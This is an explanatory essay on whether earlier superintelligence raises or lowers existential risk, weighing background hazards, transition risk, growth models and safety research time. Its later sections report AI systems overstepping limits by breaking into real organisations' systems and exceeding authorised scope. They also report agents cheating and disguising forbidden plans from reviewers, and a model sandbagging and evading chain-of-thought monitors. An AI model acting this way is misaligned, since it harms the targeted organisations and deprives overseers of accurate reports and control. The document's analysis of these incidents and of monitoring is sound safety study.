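# Does Reaching Superintelligence Sooner Raise or Lower Existential Risk? Timing, Safety and Competition

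## What "sooner" means and how a date can change the odds

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Definitions differ more in wording than in substance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) also says that it could bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances much faster than present civilisation can. Some people who expect superintelligence see it as a protection against humanity's other dangers. Many also think it could destroy humanity. This has led to a dispute over whether the world would be safer if superintelligence came earlier or later than it otherwise would.

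The danger at issue is existential risk. In the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), this is any risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent global tyranny could qualify even if nobody dies, but a world war from which humanity recovers would not. The probability of such a risk is a best current estimate, because no one can observe a frequency of human extinctions. For example, some people feared that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk given what they knew at the time.

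Superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The feared result of misalignment is a takeover, in which AI systems seize lasting control against everyone else's will.

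A small group of people using AI could also take over. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), this might well happen first, because AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping willing people who already hold power. People couldn't count on a later, more capable superintelligence to reverse the takeover, since the group in power would control that system too.

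### Three things people call "sooner"

Suppose someone says that a new chip factory will bring superintelligence sooner. This could mean that the whole field arrives earlier, because every developer can buy the chips. It could mean that only one developer arrives earlier, because the factory sells to that company alone. That would change the lead, the time by which the foremost developer is ahead of the next one. Or it could mean that less time passes between AI that can do most human work and AI that far outstrips it.

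Arguments for one sense of "sooner" often don't carry over to another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead will matter for safety, because a tight race brings the greatest risks. His argument supports one side being further ahead. It doesn't support a discovery that speeds up all sides equally, and it counts against one that helps the laggards most.

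Estimates of how long the last stretch to superintelligence will take vary widely. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to suppose that machines could already do most human jobs about as well as a typical person, and to estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take only a year and a half at full speed. The starting points differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone hoping to use this period to test and correct these systems would plan very differently for eighteen months than for thirty years.

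Faster computer hardware changes all three at once. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of chapter 14 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports his reasoning that better hardware brings the date forward and also makes the final jump faster, leaving less opportunity to respond. Faster hardware also gives small projects a better chance, which narrows the front-runner's lead.

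Starting serious research early could make superintelligence arrive sooner and still give society more time to prepare. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology outline of the same book, sets out the argument. It assumes that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has weaker technology to work with, so it takes longer to succeed, and society gets more years of serious preparation before the system exists. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because the extra years help little if society ignores the research effort until near the end.

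### Compared with what?

A claim about speeding up AI compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. If a company builds superintelligence in 2032 and a rival would have built it in 2033, the company has brought it forward by one year. Likewise, the danger the company creates is the risk with its work minus the risk without it, and the rival's system might have been just as dangerous.

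The AI Futures Project's judgments give a rough idea of how far the very largest actors can move the date of superintelligence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports these judgments: the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading frontier halted altogether. On those figures, stopping the most advanced work in the world would delay the frontier by about a year, unless the rival stopped as well. Nobody has measured this, and the figure could be well off. But it suggests that an ordinary laboratory, let alone one engineer, shifts the date by much less, perhaps by days or hours.

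A small shift can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of earlier arrival changed existential risk by half a percentage point, up or down. A contribution that brought the date forward by one day would then change the risk by about 1 in 73,000. If the catastrophe were human extinction, that would be roughly 110,000 deaths in expectation among the eight billion people alive now. Whether the contribution helps or harms depends on whether an earlier date lowers or raises the risk, not on the size of the shift. This scaling fails when a contribution also provokes rivals to speed up, because it then affects more than the arrival date.

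### State risk and transition risk

Dangers depend on time in different ways, and the forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces the usual way of sorting them to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A family in a house with bad wiring, for example, risks a fire every night, so ten years there are more dangerous than one. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes with passing from one condition to another, as when a patient has an operation under general anaesthetic. The danger of the operation itself doesn't build up while the patient waits, but the date may still matter, because the surgeons may later know a better technique or the patient may have grown weaker.

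Asteroids pose a state risk, meaning one that accumulates for as long as we are exposed to it. Without any defence, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The existence of nuclear arsenals is another state risk. Building the first superintelligence is, on Bostrom's account, a transition risk. Other things equal, a state risk should be ended soon, but a transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay. The best timing depends on whether waiting makes the transition safer.

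AI falls only partly on the transition side. Gan, an economist who models the pacing of AI development, divides its danger into two parts. The first comes with each gain in capability, because developers are training a system whose properties nobody yet knows. The second grows with each month a capable system is in use, because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing down spreads the same capability gains over more months, which leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second, unless people use the extra months to make the systems safer. This is one argument for a shorter last stretch of development, since the world would spend less time with powerful systems it doesn't fully trust.

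### Writing the total risk down

The distinction leads to a simple formula. Call C the chance of an existential catastrophe before superintelligence arrives, and F the chance that the transition fails, given that humanity has survived until then. The total risk R is:

R = C + (1 − C) × F

The first term covers futures in which humanity never reaches the transition, and the second covers those in which humanity reaches it and the transition goes wrong.

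C grows with waiting, at a rate set by the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after a year and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

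An earlier date lowers C, provided that whatever speeds up AI doesn't raise the hazard in the meantime. This raises 1 − C, the chance of reaching the transition, and so means a greater chance of facing F. An earlier date also changes F, but the direction can't be determined from the formula. Less time for safety research raises F, while changes in who builds the system, how hard they are racing, or how suddenly it arrives could raise or lower it.

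In an invented example where C is 4% and F is 20%, the total risk is 4% plus 20% of the remaining 96%, or 23.2%. If an earlier date halves C to 2% and F stays at 20%, the total falls to 21.6%. That is a drop of 1.6 points rather than 2, because some of the futures that escape other dangers still fail at the transition. If the lost time raises F to 22%, the total is about 23.6%, higher than with the later date. The two dates carry equal risk when F rises by about 1.6 points. The best date is therefore the one at which waiting slightly longer would add as much risk as it removes.

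The three meanings of "sooner" affect different parts of the formula. Speeding up the whole field reduces C but leaves less time for safety work. Moving one developer ahead of a rival that was only weeks behind hardly changes the date, so it barely affects C. It almost entirely affects F, because the developer that is now first may be more careful or less careful than the other. Shortening the last stretch can change F a lot even if the date moves by only a few months.

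One weakness of the formula is that it treats success as final, with no existential risk left once the transition has gone well. McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), defends this as a matter of definition, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. Bostrom makes a weaker claim in a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in a 2020 blog summary. He says superintelligence would virtually eliminate risks from nature but only "eliminate or reduce" many of the risks that people create. If some risk remains after a successful transition, F has to include it, and reaching the transition early is worth less.

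The other weakness is that nobody knows F. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents gave an average chance of 18% that human-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, to the point of existential catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses, the chance of irreversibly losing control is 75% over a last stretch at full speed. The questions and the assumptions about speed differ, but the gap affects how much going faster would help. If F stays fixed, halving C from 4% to 2% lowers total risk by about 1.6 percentage points when F is 18%, but by only half a point when F is 75%, because escaping other dangers helps less when the transition itself will probably fail.

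### How the question arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and that it turned most of its research to that problem. In 2020 its leadership grew pessimistic that this research would produce results in time. MIRI now calls for a complete stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

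Bostrom's 2002 paper proposed a more selective approach called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that a ban could hold back a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people might influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines come before biological weapons, for example. He wanted to speed up superintelligence too. "Getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks", he wrote, and he argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

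His main worry then was molecular nanotechnology, especially tiny self-replicating machines that could consume the biosphere. Superintelligence could help build defences against them, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. That is a decent argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but the remark about facing the danger anyway is weaker. A patient who will eventually need an operation still has reason to wait if surgeons are getting better at it. Similarly, if F falls quickly enough with time, we have no reason to hurry just because the danger is unavoidable.

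Michael Nielsen also doubts the nanotechnology step. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether lists of protective technologies simply follow whatever people are worrying about at the time. He also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, and suggests that opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or considerably delayed some types of nuclear technology by making them costly to develop. Yet he finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to protect itself.

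By 2014 Bostrom's emphasis had shifted. *Superintelligence 27* reports that he now judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, and that he thought faster hardware undesirable on balance. But he was taking the impersonal view, which counts possible future generations as well as people alive today. If only existing people matter, speed looks better, because some of them will die before advanced technology can save them.

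Whether acceleration lowers existential risk is therefore a separate question from whether it is good overall. Someone could accept that an earlier date makes a permanent catastrophe more likely and still favour it for the sake of people living now. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this view. They want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, and they want progress to come soon enough for existing people to share in it, but the weight each aim gets depends on the values of whoever is judging. Conversely, an earlier date could reduce the chance of permanent catastrophe and still be bad overall, if the rush left most people poorer or less free for a generation.

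## Dangers that accumulate while the world waits

The case for reaching superintelligence sooner begins with dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war and pandemics. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from them. It could design vaccines quickly, help states verify disarmament, or deflect asteroids. It could also help people settle beyond Earth, so that no single disaster would kill everyone.

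The argument is strongest for weapons that nobody has built yet. Only a few governments can make nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology could one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, doubts that humanity is competent enough to develop such technologies safely by itself. If superintelligence came first, humanity could face one dangerous transition unaided rather than several, which is also Bostrom's case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology.

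### How long to wait

Binder (2021) turned this trade-off into a rule for choosing the date. Let h be the yearly background hazard, meaning the chance per year that something other than the launch of superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Let r(T) be the transition risk if the launch happens T years from now. This is the F of the earlier formula, written as something that changes with the date. The probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is:

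S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − r(T))

Waiting shrinks the first factor and, for as long as the launch is getting safer, raises the second. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives the condition for the best date:

−r′(T) = h(1 − r(T))

The left side is the rate at which waiting lowers the transition risk. The right side is the rate at which other catastrophes destroy futures that would have gone well. It includes the factor 1 − r(T) because a pandemic adds no further loss in a future where the launch would have failed anyway. Waiting lowers the overall risk as long as the left side is larger.

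Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and halves every ten years. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting about 38 years minimizes the total risk of catastrophe. With a hazard of 1% a year, the best wait is about 7 years.

| Launch date | Total risk if h is 0.1% a year | Total risk if h is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 20% |
| In 7 years | 12.9% | 18.2% |
| In 38 years | 5.1% | 32.6% |

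Waiting 38 years is excellent policy at the lower hazard but disastrous at the higher one, where even the best launch date is barely better than launching today. If the hazard is above about 1.7% a year, the rule favours launching immediately.

The rule also sets a ceiling on the transition risk worth accepting. If r falls by a constant proportion λ each year, the ceiling is h/(h + λ). Here λ is about 6.9%, so the ceiling is 1.4% at the lower hazard and 12.6% at the higher one. A higher initial transition risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the ceiling. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war, however, may put its own yearly hazard well above humanity's, which raises its ceiling. It would then rationally launch a system that humanity as a whole should still hold back.

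If the hazard never falls, then under the rule, launching eventually is always the right choice, however dangerous the system, because a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end. This is a reason not to wait forever, but waiting for decades could still be justified.

### How large the background hazard is

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). He put the risk from AI alone at 10%. The total can be used as h only after excluding the AI risk, because the rule already counts that under r.

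Most of the remaining risk comes from technologies still to be developed. Ord gave 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. He gave about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. If these risks are independent, they combine to nearly 9% over the century, or about 0.09% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, the example above means waiting about 40 years.

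Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage saying that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". But a difference of one order of magnitude is enough to change the answer from waiting 38 years to waiting 7. The seven-year answer assumes a hazard of 1% a year, which adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. Anyone who relies on it has to believe that dangers other than superintelligence will probably end or cripple civilisation within a hundred years.

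A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower numbers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, an average of roughly 0.08% a year. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%, or roughly 0.01% a year. Both figures include extinction caused by AI. Using the annual rates as h without any correction would imply waits of about 41 and 67 years in the example. The figures somewhat understate h in one respect, because they leave out existential catastrophes other than extinction.

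According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, the organisers had hoped that debate and prize money would bring the two groups together, but the groups didn't converge in most categories of risk. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a track record.

Events since then give mixed evidence about whether non-AI risk has risen. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war. The COVID-19 pandemic exposed weak institutions but also drove advances in vaccine development. These changes would have to multiply the whole non-AI hazard by ten to raise it from 0.1% to 1% a year.

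### Why the slow dangers matter less than the new ones

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he calculates that all state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, total about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He concludes that if state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

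McAleese puts the combined risk from new technologies at about 8% this century, close to Ord's figure for AI. He treats these as transition risks too, because much of the danger would come when someone first develops the technology. Averaged over the century, they add about 0.08 percentage points a year, far below the one point he thinks alignment research removes. But the risk may not be spread evenly. If a cheap way to make pandemics were due in 2035, superintelligence in 2034 might prevent a catastrophe that superintelligence in 2036 would be too late to stop.

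McAleese's guess about alignment supports waiting even more strongly than the halving example does. If the transition risk falls steadily by one percentage point a year, then under Binder's rule the best choice at any background hazard below 1% a year is to wait the full fifty years until the transition risk reaches zero. McAleese calls his estimate very uncertain, and how fast the transition risk really falls is a large question. But on this calculation, an advocate of speed has to establish either that the background hazard is high or that waiting does little to make the launch safer.

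McAleese's state-risk figure may be too low because, as he notes himself, a war between great powers could fall well short of an existential catastrophe and still wreck the cooperation that a safe transition depends on. A yearly chance of such a war would make r(T) worse in some futures, so a delay could add more risk than his figure of 0.003%.

### Growth, wealth and the time of perils

Binder's example keeps the background hazard fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it vary with the level of technology, and arrive at a more general argument for speed. Suppose the world passes through each level of technology once, and each level has its own hazard rate δ(A). The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

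H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

The risk from a dangerous stretch of technological development is inversely proportional to the pace of technology, dA/dt. Doubling the pace halves the time spent in the stretch, and so halves the risk. People living through the acceleration might see the yearly danger rise and conclude that speed was making things worse, when the danger had only come sooner and would end sooner.

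A temporary acceleration helps only if the hazard is already on course to fall towards zero fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain with or without the acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes help even then, because a hazard that was falling too slowly may now fall fast enough. The "time of perils" view, famously expressed by Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, is the hope that humanity is passing through a brief dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that its supporters have mostly asserted it. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have defended the claim "surprisingly little, for its importance". If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, we need some reason to expect more technology to make it safer.

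Their reason is that societies choose more safety as they grow richer. In the fuller version of the model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. A poor society accepts risky technologies as they come because it gains a lot from extra consumption. As it grows richer, it gains less from consuming more and has a more valuable future to lose, so it spends more on safety or bans more of what is dangerous. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which economists have argued pollution also follows as countries grow richer. Expecting faster growth later also makes the future worth more, which justifies stricter safety policy now.

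In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the last. If every doubling adds as much as the one before, society keeps buying more safety, but the hazard falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. They think the evidence favours the first case.

They illustrate the model with a hazard of 0.1% a year today, taken from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work, and set it to start falling in about 25 years. The probability of long-run survival is then about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several of the inputs to make the illustration clear, so the figures aren't forecasts. Still, the gain is so small that the model gives little support for hurrying superintelligence. If skipping that decade cut the chance of a successful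 transition by more than about 1.1%, the benefit would be gone.

The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools and policies improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. Total risk then stays finite if dangerous technology grows slowly enough, but if it outpaces safety improvements, total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Accelerating AI alone looks much more like this counterexample than the main model, because courts, treaties and vaccine factories don't automatically speed up with AI.

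### When development itself is the danger

The dangers discussed so far come from having a technology. If the danger comes from developing it instead, much of the argument for speed disappears. For example, if reaching superintelligence requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6% whether they take five years or twenty. Charles Jones's growth models, which weigh prosperity against existential risk, assume something like this.

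Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise the case by making the yearly hazard proportional to the pace of development raised to a power, ζ. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to the total hazard. At ζ = 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard but only halves the time, so the total doubles. This would fit a world in which people running many experiments at once miss warnings they would have caught by running them one at a time. When ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total.

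Good safety policy can make speed look better again, since a faster pace gives the planner more reason to spend on safety at any given moment. With the values used in the illustration, acceleration would then lower total risk for any ζ below 5. But this applies only once society is making sacrifices for safety, which in the illustration starts decades from now. It also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does, unlike protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. The paper presents the exercise as limited and leaves the general effect of speed on transition risk open.

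The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, add that if the hazard rises steeply enough with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate can be finite, so growth can be too fast as well as too slow.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanent stagnation is fatal because even a small hazard adds up over unlimited time. A five-year pause at 0.1% a year adds about half a percentage point of risk, which may be worth accepting if the transition becomes safer in the meantime. Some readers have drawn conclusions that do not follow from the model. 2PM argues that a pause merely increases exposure, and *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, suggests that slowing AI progress "may be the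 biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways wealth lowers the hazard.

In the state-risk model, speed matters more when the peak of the danger is higher. If crossing the peak means a cumulative hazard of 3, the chance of survival is about 5%, and crossing it in half the time raises that to 22%. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that hurrying fails if the peak is high enough, as it might be for advanced AI, which isn't quite right within this model. The commenter's better point is that people can also lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues as before.

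Wealth may not make states as cautious as the planner in the model, either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, one commenter notes that fear of conquest can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it becomes. For example, the societies that held the Cold War arsenals were the richest that had ever existed.

### Would superintelligence remove the hazard?

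Part of the danger during the wait comes from AI itself. Systems well short of superintelligence might help people make pathogens or attack infrastructure, and faster AI development would bring those abilities sooner. Total exposure need not rise, though, because faster development would also shorten the wait. Suppose such systems add 0.3 percentage points a year to the background risk until superintelligence arrives. They would add about 3 percentage points over ten years and 1.5 over five.

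Now suppose governments can remove the added danger with better screening and vaccines, but need five years to do it. The slower path then also has only five years of exposure, so hurrying doesn't shorten it. If rushed development makes the tools more dangerous in each of those years, hurrying increases the risk. So a high background hazard isn't automatically a reason to accelerate AI. Whether it is depends on how much of the hazard AI is causing and whether defences improve as fast as the hazard grows.

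Even a system that doesn't turn on its makers could leave the other dangers in place. *AI acceleration* reports that Aschenbrenner's main fear about superintelligence is that it will give many people cheap access to new means of mass destruction. In one case of the growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI runs the world but does nothing to reduce existential risks, and faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction.

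Binder's rule can be used even if superintelligence would remove only part of the background hazard. The h in the rule should then be only that part, because the rest remains whether the launch comes early or late and so does not affect the comparison over any fixed period. If superintelligence would remove half the hazard, the best wait rises from about 7 years to about 16 for a background hazard of 1% a year, and from 38 to 48 for 0.1% a year.

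Removing the hazard could also require dangerous measures. McAleese suggests that if anyone could make a deadly pathogen at home, preventing it might take universal surveillance or far better global coordination. Whoever ran the surveillance could use it to rule permanently. Ord calls one such outcome a "world in chains", a global totalitarian regime that no one could resist. That would also count as an existential catastrophe. An early superintelligence that ended biological danger through such surveillance would move risk from h into r.

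Measures other than superintelligence can also lower the background hazard, h. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well cut pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. In the worked example, lowering the background hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year cuts the lowest achievable total risk from 18.2% to 5.1%, mostly because humanity can then wait another three decades for a safer launch.

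## Time for safety research, and what piles up during a delay

Binder's rule takes as given how fast the transition risk falls. In practice, the risk falls only if people use the time to learn how to build safer systems, and that learning needs at least three things.

Safety research draws on three inputs. The first is calendar time, because some ideas have to come one after another. Researchers can't test a fix for a hidden flaw until someone has found a way to detect the flaw. A solution that needs ten such steps of six months each takes five years, and hiring twice as many researchers won't halve that. The second is access to systems close to the dangerous ones, since researchers may learn little about a strong model from the faults of a weak one. The third is AI labour, meaning safety research that AI systems do themselves.

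An earlier launch date always leaves safety researchers less calendar time. Its effect on their access to near-dangerous systems and to AI labour is less obvious, because both arrive sooner along with the danger. The effect depends on how long researchers have them before launch. If everything comes two years earlier, researchers lose two years of early work but spend just as long with near-dangerous systems. If the last stretch of development gets shorter, they lose months in which they would have had time, access and AI labour together.

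Suppose, for illustration, that a month of safety research in the last stretch before superintelligence achieves as much as five months of research today. Bringing the whole schedule forward by two years then loses 24 months of research at today's pace. Cutting the last stretch from eighteen months to nine loses the equivalent of 45, even though superintelligence arrives only nine months sooner. Nobody has measured the true ratio, though Bostrom also expects safety work to go through faster and slower phases, and Gan's model assigns a value to an extra month.

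If late months are worth that much more, developers have a reason to hurry now and wait later. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists this among the reasons people give against slowing down. Developers would get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. The plan is sound if they can tell where to stop and actually do so. If they don't stop in time, they have given up the early years and gained nothing. Some early work is also hard to replace, such as agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify going further.

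Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, points out that the time available for research still matters even if AIs do nearly all the work. A project might need nine months of thinking and programming and three months of experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming thirty times faster, the project would still take about 3.3 months. It would take twelve days only if the experiments also ran thirty times faster.

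### What automated researchers have managed

The best recent evidence on AI labour comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

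Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

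The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also improved on the untrained model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods, and they proposed 30 covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the agents' winning methods against an average human attempt. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

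The humans also couldn't test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The scoring made this worse for the humans, since a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest. That would still be very useful, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

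The other notable result involved a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, which people would need if each new system were more capable than its overseers. But the two models were only two points apart on a common capability index (156 and 158), and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the same kind of audit score that was used to measure its success.

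Improving safety may also have reduced ability somewhat. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Those drops were within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

The bigger difference between this study and aligning a superintelligence is that somebody had already identified and measured all ten failures, so the agents had a score to raise. A dangerous new failure might have no benchmark, or might appear only after days of independent work, and a researcher who needs a week per trial can't run 150 trials in two days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive long further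 training on other tasks.

Using AI for safety research also requires trusting it. The experimenters found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most cases an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a concern if the plan is to run thousands of agents together. So AI labour could make a short delay far more productive, but mainly on problems where someone can check the answer.

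### What access can and can't reveal

Developers have already learned things they hadn't predicted from close access to their models. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

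OpenAI did something similar after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. It built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a good example of learning from access, because a real failure led to a test that the next model passed. Passing the test doesn't show that the underlying problem is gone. OpenAI has reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

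Access is also less useful if researchers can't see why a system acts as it does. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

By September 2026 there was evidence that models' written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*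 describes independent findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that the reasoning it did show was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. That's encouraging, though flags are harder to interpret when monitoring has become less reliable. OpenAI says Astra's alignment results also improved across a range of other tests.

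None of this establishes that a superintelligence would hide its intentions. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. The UK's AI minister said it was too early to call the change a trend. Even if this monitoring method fails on more advanced systems, a different one might work.

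But the finding does weaken the case for rushing towards near-dangerous systems to study them. That case depends on systems becoming more informative as they get closer to the dangerous ones. If they also become harder to read, some of the benefit of access is lost. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote on X that monitoring written reasoning has "no good substitute now". Finding a substitute takes time, and researchers would want one before the current method fails.

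The decline might also depend partly on choices that developers can still change. Astra uses "looped" processing, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. OpenAI was confident that Astra's new architecture hadn't caused the decline, but experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the looped technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against continuing to scale at maximum speed for much longer.

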